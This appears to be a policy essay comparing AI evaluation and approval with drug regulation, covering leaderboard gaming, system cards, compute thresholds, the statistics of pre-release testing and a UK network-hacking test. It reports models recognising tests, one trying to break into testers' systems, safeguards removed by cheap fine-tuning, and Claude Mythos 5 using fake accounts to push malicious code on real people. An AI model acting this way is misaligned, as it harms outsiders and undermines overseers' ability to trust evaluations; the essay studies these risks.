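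Gray Swan keeps its questions secret so that developers can't train on them. This usually helps, but perhaps not always. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI developers compete for customers and high test scores. In the simulation, secret questions narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The paper uses this simplified simulation to suggest ideas for real studies, not to predict what will happen.

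Another problem with adding up several tests is that they may measure the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) examined results from eight safety tests on 192 models. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused, how truthful they were and how they handled requests that are harmful only in context. A combined score can therefore count strict refusal several times while appearing to cover many dangers. The same methods could also detect when a company had changed the model behind its service, which would help anyone relying on an old rating.

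### Twenty-seven tries for one score

The best-known AI rankings measure ability, and a change at the top makes the news. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on one of them in November. Rankings also influence safety ratings, since the Future of Life Institute used a leaderboard called Arena to help choose which companies to grade.

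On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula turns the votes into scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed two million Arena contests and found that Arena let a few large developers test many unreleased versions of a model in private and then publish a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

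Some of the benefit of choosing the highest-scoring version is luck. If the 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each measured score up or down by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually correct this, as long as the old votes did not count. They would not correct for the developer's ability to choose the version whose style voters happen to like.

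Meta announced that Llama 4 had reached second place on Arena, but the version ranked there was an experimental one, adjusted for conversation, that the public could not download. When Arena added the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd. Arena then changed its rules.

Large developers also received more of the votes and requests, which they can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In an experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test of similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor whose models were also on Arena. They disclosed this, and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models less often than others.

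LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total, and that the 8.8% figure in *The Leaderboard Illusion* left out models such as Llama. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The paper gives 8.9% as the share of *fully* open-source models and lists open-weight models separately at 29.7%, for a combined 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that a claimed gain of more than 100 points from private testing came from numbers unrelated to its leaderboard.

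The Decoder reports that Arena denied that submitting more versions for private testing automatically gave a developer an advantage, and said it tried to meet every developer's request for tests. Arena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of versions and release the highest-scoring one without disclosing the others.

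Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Like developers on Arena, drug companies could choose which results to publish, and some published their successful antidepressant trials and withheld the others, but they still had to show every trial to the FDA.

### System cards and drug labels

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. This is the closest thing an AI model has to a label. Some system cards are more than 100 pages long. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into trading cards so that readers can compare models and see what the developers left out.

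The FDA negotiates the wording of a drug's label with the company before approving the drug. American prescription labels present the same subjects in the same order, so a doctor can find the warnings for two drugs in the same place and compare them. Since 2006, new labels have begun with half a page of highlights. It is illegal to sell a drug whose label is false or misleading.

Laws such as California's SB 53 now require large AI developers to publish some information about their models, but no regulator negotiates the text of a system card before the model goes on sale. The developer largely chooses which tests to run, which results to emphasize and how to describe them.

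Wan and colleagues found that companies often published test scores without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic facts about the model, such as its size and design.

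Unlike drug labels, system cards sometimes describe strange or embarrassing behavior that no rule required the developer to report. A standard format might make the cards easier to compare, but it could also encourage developers to report only what the format requires.

### Is disclosure enough?

Brundage and colleagues argue that disclosure alone cannot give people good reason to trust the most advanced AI. Some important facts have to stay secret. A company that published exactly how it protects its model's weights would help thieves, and publishing the questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge could help terrorists and could also help developers get a better score. The Future of Life Institute ran into this problem when it found too little public information to grade how much companies spend on protecting their weights.

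Other facts could be public but would mean little to most readers. A statement that a model failed to complete a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed, and only an expert who can see how they ran the test can judge that. Brundage and colleagues add that a company may soften or withhold bad results. The auditors they propose would see the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with a company's finances.

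Disclosure can change what companies do even when few people read it. American food labels have had to list trans fats, which contribute to heart disease, since 2006. Manufacturers changed their recipes, and government researchers found that the level of trans fats in white adults' blood fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009, though local bans and bad publicity also contributed. But AI safety has no equivalent to the trans fat figure, a single number that any laboratory can check.

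Pressure to disclose has also worked on AI companies. In 2024 the transparency index requested reports from developers, and the average company published new information on about 17 of the 100 items. The disappointing 2025 results suggest that this progress depends on companies' willingness to cooperate, which supports making disclosure compulsory as much as it supports replacing it with audits.

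Companies may also keep more secret than they need to. IBM disclosed six items that no other company did, evidently thinking this wouldn't ruin its business. But IBM's models are not among the most capable, and a frontier developer has more to lose from copying and theft.

Audits need disclosure as well. If an AI auditor published only "pass", or a government kept its tests secret, the public would learn as little as customers of the peanut plant and the melon farm learned from the audits of those businesses. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. Auditors could keep dangerous details confidential and still publish what they examined, what the company refused to show them and who paid them.

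## The argument for approving AI models, and the problem of defining the product

Ratings and audits leave the developer to decide whether to release its model. Under approval regulation, a public authority would decide. People proposed this for AI well before ChatGPT appeared.

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt compared complex algorithms with drugs, which doctors often prescribe without knowing exactly how they work. He wanted a federal agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until it had reviewed them. In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like regime that would weigh risks and benefits before large-scale deployment, as Carpenter and Ezell recount. The AI Now Institute quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling senators that he favored creating an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability.

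Two later papers give more detailed proposals. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 paper, by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, proposes requiring approval for *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. *Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024) instead draws on aircraft certification, and would require a developer to get permission to train a very large model and again to deploy it.

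In 2026 the White House adviser Kevin Hassett also compared AI oversight to drug approval. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, did the same. According to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Hinton came across the idea at a closed briefing for US senators and liked it because it makes the developer prove that a model is safe.

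### What has to be true

The proposals differ, but all of them depend on roughly the same premises:

1. Some of the harms that advanced AI could cause are grave and hard to reverse.
2. There is a definable product for an authority to approve or refuse.
3. Tests before release can reveal the danger.
4. A competent and independent judge exists.
5. The authority can enforce its decision, including after release.
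6. The harm prevented is worth more than the benefits delayed.

The argument for the first premise is that some mistakes with AI cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies the way a drug company can recall pills. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged that foundation models could pose risks as severe as those of the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers, though it said the exact risks were still unclear. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine a world-ending catastrophe. A regulator should also consider how people would respond to a danger as it emerged.

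Even if the premise is true, it applies to few AI systems. Software that sorts holiday photographs, for example, does not need a government licence. The law therefore has to specify which systems need approval and what an approval covers.

### A poor fit, but not an impossible one

Carpenter and Ezell group the conditions that make drug approval work under three headings and ask whether frontier AI meets them. *Scope* concerns whether the law can define which products and firms it covers. *Observability* concerns whether tests exist that measure the risk, and whether the regulator can check that firms ran them properly. *Enforceability* concerns whether a firm could develop or release a model without permission, in secret or from another country.

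In 2024 they found a poor fit on all three. In their judgment, the greatest obstacles were enforcing the rules and the lack of established signs that a model could cause a catastrophe. They stressed that this was not "an impossibility result". Drug approval did not begin with the right conditions either, and Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until pharmacology and statistics had made such proof possible. Lighter rules for AI, such as a duty to register models and report test results, could help regulators learn what a stricter regime would need.

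Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from experience is less attractive if the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe. Learning from experience also takes time, and according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), Hinton guesses that things will be far worse in a year or two.

### Five things an authority could approve

In drug approval, a company can tell from the molecule when it needs a new approval. The regulator can also use the molecule to combine evidence, because cases of liver damage in Ohio and Oregon can count against the same drug. Both tasks would be harder under AI regulation, because the developer may change the model between one report of harm and the next.

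An authority could approve the training run, the model, the product built on the model, each update, or the firm. The table shows how each option would apply to three awkward cases.

| What the authority approves | A fine-tuned copy | A new tool attached to an old model | A model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training run | Missed if the extra training is small | Missed | Covered, but before there is a finished model to test |
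| The model, meaning one exact set of weights | Covered as a new model, however slight the change | Missed, because the weights are the same | Covered only if the company needs approval before internal use |
| The product | Covered if somebody sells it | Covered as a change to the product | Missed |
| Each update | Covered if the developer makes it | Covered if the developer adds the tool | Missed if the rule applies only to released models |
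| The firm | Covered if the firm makes it | Covered if the firm adds the tool | Covered |

An authority can easily tell whether two sets of weights are identical. In that sense a model is better defined than a pill, whose ingredients vary slightly from batch to batch. But if every change to the weights, such as fine-tuning, made a new product, the authority would have more products than it could approve. The website Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them altered copies of a few originals.

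Exempting small changes doesn't work either. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. The FDA has a similar problem when a company changes how it makes an approved drug. It requires advance approval only for changes likely to affect the drug's quality or safety. Chemists can usually predict which changes those are, but AI developers often have to make the change and test the model to find out.

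A model that can only write text might explain how to break into a computer network, and the same model might be able to do it if given a tool that lets it run programs. Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to improve a finished model, including tools, better instructions and software that lets it work in many steps. Most raised test scores as much as using more than five times the computing power in training would have. An authority could approve a model for use only with certain tools, but the developer's customers can attach their own, and if the model is open-weight, the developer may never find out.

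A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unreleased AI model can still do harm, because thieves could steal the weights and use them. The company's own staff could also use the model. In 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. A law that required approval only before sale would not have covered how OpenAI used that model internally.

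Salvador's answer is to start the approval process before training. The developer would tell the regulator what it planned to build, how capable it expected the model to be at each stage, and how it would protect the weights. During training, the two sides would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and a model that passed would receive a document setting out how the developer could deploy it. The weakness is that the first decision rests on a forecast. Salvador also names unauthorized use, including use inside the company, as one of the plan's main challenges.

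None of the five covers every case. Aviation has the same difficulty, and the FAA deals with it by separately certifying an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it, each finished aircraft and the airline that flies it. An AI authority could likewise license the firm, which would cover internal use and security, and approve each major model together with its tools and safeguards. Proposals such as the US FRONTIER Act of 2026 already call for assessing developers. Neither approval would cover a stranger who downloads an open-weight model and alters it, so the authority would have to judge such a model before release on the assumption that someone will alter it.

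### Choosing models by computing power

An authority also has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what they can do. Most proposals base that choice on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

A common way to estimate the computation used in training is to multiply the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. For each fragment, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weight. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold beyond which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", but below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53.

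Training compute has advantages as a filter. The developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and more compute has usually meant a more capable model. Heavy compute use is also hard to hide because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, a very large training run needs a data center, whose owner could notice and report it.

However, as training becomes more efficient, models of a given ability can fall below a fixed compute threshold. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years with an eighth as many. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. V3 did better on most tests than the original GPT-4, which had used an estimated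 2 × 10²⁵.

Training compute also does not reflect anything that improves the model later, such as new tools or more time to reason about each answer. It is a poor guide to the risks of specialized models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models, because even a fairly small biological model might help someone design a dangerous virus.

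Fine-tuning is the hardest case for this kind of rule. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the Llama model, that would be more than 10²⁵ operations. The fine-tuning that removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo used a tiny fraction of the model's original training compute.

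Thresholds can also cover safe models, and Salvador worries that they would put these models through an expensive process. Thresholds work better for choosing which models deserve a closer look than for deciding which are dangerous. EU rules allow exceptions to the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

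### The model or the application?

The AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute both studied the FDA and came to different conclusions about where approval belongs.

AI Now thinks the FDA's approach fits best where AI has a particular use. A hospital can check whether a program finds tumors, and an employer can check whether one picks good job candidates. AI Now doubts that anyone could identify all of a foundation model's possible harms in advance. It suggests that regulators draw instead on financial regulation, where officials watch for failures that could spread from one bank to the rest of the system. Foundation model developers would still have to document their models and training data, because companies that build on the models need that information for their own tests.

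AI Now also points out that the FDA considers both whether a drug works and whether it is safe. Debates about AI safety often skip whether a product works, although no one can judge whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of the benefit. That evidence is much easier to collect for a tumor detector than for a general-purpose model.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants oversight at every layer of the supply chain. Developers would notify the regulator of large training runs, and a foundation model would need approval before release, because its faults can then spread into thousands of products. Existing agencies would then approve high-risk applications, and companies that host models would have to help remove harmful ones. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Dunlop argued for a central regulator for foundation models because nobody had yet established what safety meant for them, and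 said that agencies that already knew a sector could handle the applications.

AI Now has the better argument for most everyday harms, since whether a mistake matters depends on what the model is being used for. But approving specific uses does little to stop somebody from using a general-purpose chatbot to plan a biological attack, because no company would have submitted that use for an agency to review.

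An authority could limit its approval review of a foundation model to a few grave dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and leave everything else to the agencies that oversee the model's uses. The authority would then not have to declare the model safe for every purpose. It would still need a good list of dangers and tests that could detect them.

### What AI medical devices show

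The FDA already authorizes AI, one medical product at a time. It had authorized almost 1,000 AI devices when agency officials published *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), and the total has since passed 1,200. Many of them analyze medical images. A program that flags possible bleeding on a brain scan, for example, has a stated use, a known kind of input and a right answer that radiologists can supply.

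About 96% of these devices reached the market through a process called *510(k)*, named after a section of the drug and device law. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, instead of proving from scratch that it is safe and effective. An equivalent device has the same intended use, and any technical differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. Showing this often requires no clinical trial.

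The comparison saves time, but small differences can accumulate over a long chain of devices. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the chain of earlier devices behind a metal hip implant that its maker, DePuy, recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. The chain went back more than five decades and included designs that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often. AI developers release new versions so often that a regulator would be tempted to compare each with the last. If each version were 10% riskier than the one before, the risk would more than double after eight releases.

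Software also changes after the FDA has cleared it. A manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. For the brain scan program, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the program still finds at least as many bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law.

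Change plans are the best existing way to handle updates. They work when the manufacturer can say in advance what will change and the device will keep doing the same job, but general-purpose models often don't meet these conditions.

### The FDA tries generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, is hard for this system to handle. In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that makes no policy and leaves open whether its ideas would need a new law. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the agency's concern that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test in the usual way.

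According to Covington, the FDA's position is that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model, which device makers could cite in their applications. Filing it would not authorize the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

This leaves the manufacturer responsible for something it doesn't control. Suppose a company uses another company's model to build a program that advises patients on whether to go to the emergency room. If the developer updates the model, the medical device changes too, and its manufacturer may not know. The FDA asked how manufacturers should detect such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible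 responses, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect.

The intended use can also shift during a conversation, which may begin with general information about chest pain and end with an instruction to take a particular drug. The FDA suggested judging risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, but both may increase within a few minutes. Covington adds that the agency did not say which generative AI functions count as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot may answer the same question about chest pain even though its developer never offered it as a medical product.

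The agency modeled the testing on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its medical knowledge and safety, similar to an exam. The manufacturer would then test it in conditions closer to practice, for instance by running it alongside real care without letting its answers affect any patient.

More than 500 comments arrived, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, objected to testing for general "competency" and wanted tests of the specific tasks each device performs. This objection has merit. An exam is a reasonable guide to a doctor's competence because people who can pass it usually have many other abilities it doesn't test, but a model may pass and still make a mistake no doctor would. The Chamber also warned that sharp lines between risk categories would encourage manufacturers to design around them instead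 of reducing the risk.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raised a more basic objection. Manufacturers normally specify what a device must do and derive from that the results it must achieve in testing. The FDA did not explain how to do this for a device with open-ended uses, and Lenz, a medical device specialist, thinks that question should come before any discussion of test methods.

The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if manufacturers monitored their devices more closely afterward. Lenz writes that the FDA allowed this tradeoff in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. That may be changing. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that the government is letting some medical AI reach patients before its safety is proven. The FDA's experience with drugs is a reason for caution,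 since companies often finished their follow-up studies late or not at all.

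## What tests before release can show about an AI model

An authority that reviewed AI models for a few grave dangers would mostly see clean results, because developers would fix frequent failures before submitting a model. Even in a large test, the number of trials limits how much a clean result can prove.

### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in answer to a fraction *p* of medical questions, and testers send it *n* such questions, chosen independently. Each answer has a 1 − *p* chance of being safe, so the chance that all of them are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how high *p* could be without making their clean result a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, they draw the line at a 5% chance. The highest believable *p* then satisfies

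(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials with no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Similarly, if a chatbot answers 10,000 test questions without giving dangerous advice, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, if people asked it 100 million comparable questions a day, it would give 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the upper limit to one dangerous answer a day would take 300 million test questions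 with no dangerous answers.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the failure is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If the model passes all 520 requests, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7% under Kaur's formula. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%. At these lower rates, one harmful answer in the 520 would be stronger evidence than a clean result, because it would raise the probability to 61%.

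If the higher rate were below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean answers would not halve the odds that it is the true one. Kaur, who works for a security company's research lab, does not claim that models help with weapons that rarely, because hardly anyone has measured how often they do. But if such help is that rare, Kaur thinks developers should look for another kind of evidence instead of building larger test sets for it.

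### Attackers do not choose at random

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. If testers make 10,000 requests by changing a few words in 100 originals, they may have little more than 100 independent trials, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.03% to about 3%.

Using tests to predict how often a model will fail also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. This is reasonable for accidents, such as a wrong dose in an answer about painkillers, because users run into them without trying. The assumption fails for attacks. Suppose one wording in a million gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Testers who try 10,000 random wordings have a 1% chance of finding it. An attacker can search for weeks, use what earlier attackers learned, and post the successful wording online, where thousands of people can copy it. The failure rate in use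 would then be unrelated to the rate in the test.

When testing a model's safeguards against attack, it makes more sense to measure how much effort a skilled tester needs to get around them. A British government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the institute's testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, one method that works on many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

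Using skilled attackers can also make a clean result much stronger evidence of safety. Kaur imagines a team that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt by that team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test requests, if a dangerous model fails on 0.1% of those requests and a safe one on 0.05%. A team that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model provides no evidence of which kind it is testing. It is hard to find out which kind of team one has, because that requires trying the team on models already known to be safe or dangerous.

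Agents complicate the count further, because an attack on a computer network has several stages. Suppose there are three, and an agent has a 10% chance of getting through each. If it has to start again after every failure, only about one attempt in 1,000 will succeed. If it can retry the stage it failed, it will need about 30 tries in total, on average. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) concludes that a clean record puts an upper limit on the risk of a whole attack only if testers make an assumption about what the attacker loses with each failure.

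### A failure rate fixed in advance

Levy and Perl want an authority to set the highest acceptable failure rate before anyone tests a system. They compare this limit to a speed limit, which reflects how many road deaths a society will accept in return for faster travel. They write that no major jurisdiction has made such a choice for AI.

Their statistical method is meant to improve on the rule of three by using near misses. In their example, a car brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. Testers take a photograph that the system classifies correctly and make many altered copies, adding glare, a scratched lens or the electronic noise of an aging sensor. For each copy, they record the system's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the testers can calculate from its shape how often a score would be high enough to cause a mistake,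 even if none of the copies caused one.

As an invented example, suppose the scores average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system makes a mistake when a score passes 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and if the scores follow a bell curve, they pass it about once in a billion times. Testing a few thousand altered copies would then seem to establish a failure rate that the rule of three could confirm only with three billion trials.

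This method is weak because its estimate of the failure rate depends on the far end of the curve, where the testers have no data. With a few thousand scores, they can check whether the middle looks like a bell curve, but not whether extreme scores are somewhat more common than the curve predicts. If they are, the true failure rate could be thousands of times higher than the estimate.

The testers repeat the calculation for many photographs and average the results. They then add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that does not assume a bell curve. For *n* photographs, the margin at 99% confidence is √(ln 100 ÷ (2*n*)), so a margin of 1 in 100 takes about 23,000 photographs. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours for the braking system. A margin of one in a billion would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs. They acknowledge that the formula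 is very conservative, and they present the braking system as a proof of concept, without results from a real one.

Researchers have checked the method on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where a computer can calculate the exact failure rate. The estimates came within 1% of the exact figures and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. Such estimates are useful for comparing systems, but they don't test a claim of one failure in a billion.

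This method is harder to apply to language models. When researchers added typing errors to sentences, the scores often did not fit a bell curve, even after a mathematical adjustment. In one experiment, the estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, but it carried no guarantee because the scores did not fit the curve. Levy and Perl suggest limiting the certificate to changes where the scores do fit, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The certificate would then not cover typing errors, which users often make.

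Failure is also harder to define for a language model, since it may take a chemist to decide whether a page of advice about solvents is dangerous. Levy and Perl add that random samples can miss a small group of inputs that lead to catastrophic results, the case that worries people most about frontier models.

Setting a limit on the failure rate before testing is a good idea even without the statistics. Drug companies have to name their main outcome before they see the results. An AI developer that hasn't set a limit in advance can look at its model's failure rate and then decide that it is low enough.

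### What a drug trial has that an AI test lacks

The rule of three also applies to drug trials, and regulators still rely on them. Drug trials have other strengths that AI tests mostly lack.

A drug trial can reveal a harm nobody expected, because patients take the drug for weeks or months and doctors record whatever goes wrong. Most AI tests record only the answers to questions chosen in advance. An exception came in July 2026, when the AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A set of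 fixed questions would not have exposed this behaviour. The long task that did expose it gave the model room to act, which also put outsiders at risk.

Rewording a harmful request can change whether a model refuses it, whereas a drug's effect doesn't depend on how the doctor words the prescription. If one wording in 20 gets through, a tester who tries only one wording has a 95% chance of missing the problem. Testing each request in many wordings helps, but it multiplies the number of tests.

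Testers may miss an ability that a model has if they give it too little time or the wrong tools, and users may find better tools a month after release. Testers can also overestimate a model's ability if it cheats. In its trends report, the AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, and treats the number of cases it finds as a minimum.

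Finally, AI tests become outdated. Trials can measure survival the same way for decades, but a test of hacking ability stops being useful once every new model completes it. Dave and colleagues note that researchers have also documented test questions leaking into models' training data. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and two OpenAI models broke into it on its first use. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected it to last much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

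### When the product recognizes the test

Repeating Volkswagen's emissions test in the laboratory would have produced the same false result every time. Likewise, if an AI model behaved well only when it detected a test, ten thousand clean answers would be evidence only about its behavior in tests. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts one strategy as soon as it suspects a test, its answers are not independent trials, and together they may reveal little more than that one choice.

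Models can learn to recognize tests because their training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and many test scenarios look artificial. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be under evaluation.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently, so testers need to know whether the suspicion changes its behavior. Anthropic has tried to detect such changes with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, these tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report whether this awareness made the model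 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to discount the results. Testers could estimate the effect by running the same task in more and less realistic settings and comparing the model's behavior.

A model can also use its suspicion that it is being tested as an excuse for harmful behavior. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real, because a model that makes this mistake in a test could also make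 it in real use.

Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized the test. An authority deciding whether to approve one of them would need to know which explanation is correct.

### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

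Most of these problems matter much less when a test finds a dangerous ability than when it finds nothing, and Zero Energy is a good example.

Zero Energy imitates the computer network of a company that does sensitive research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weakness for models to find in earlier networks of this kind, but it planted none in Zero Energy. Each model had to find its own way in, working alone and without internet access.

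The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in during every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

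Twelve runs are plenty for this purpose, since even one success would have shown that the attack was possible. The reasoning behind the rule of three also works in reverse: if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The models also carried out original security research and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in these tests before.

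Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out clear limits to the result. The network was smaller than most company networks, and it had automatic defenses but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. So the test shows that the models can take over a well-defended network from the inside, but not that they could get into one from outside or avoid being caught.

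The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. This was the right way to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, but it does not show what an ordinary customer could do. A regulator would need to test the safeguards separately, and even if the testers could not get past them, attackers still might.

According to Constantin, the institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted only from November 10 to 13, shortly before the model's release. The results supported OpenAI's judgment that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety framework. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who wanted fuller access.

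GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. The institute acknowledged that the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. It describes its results as a lower bound on what models can do.

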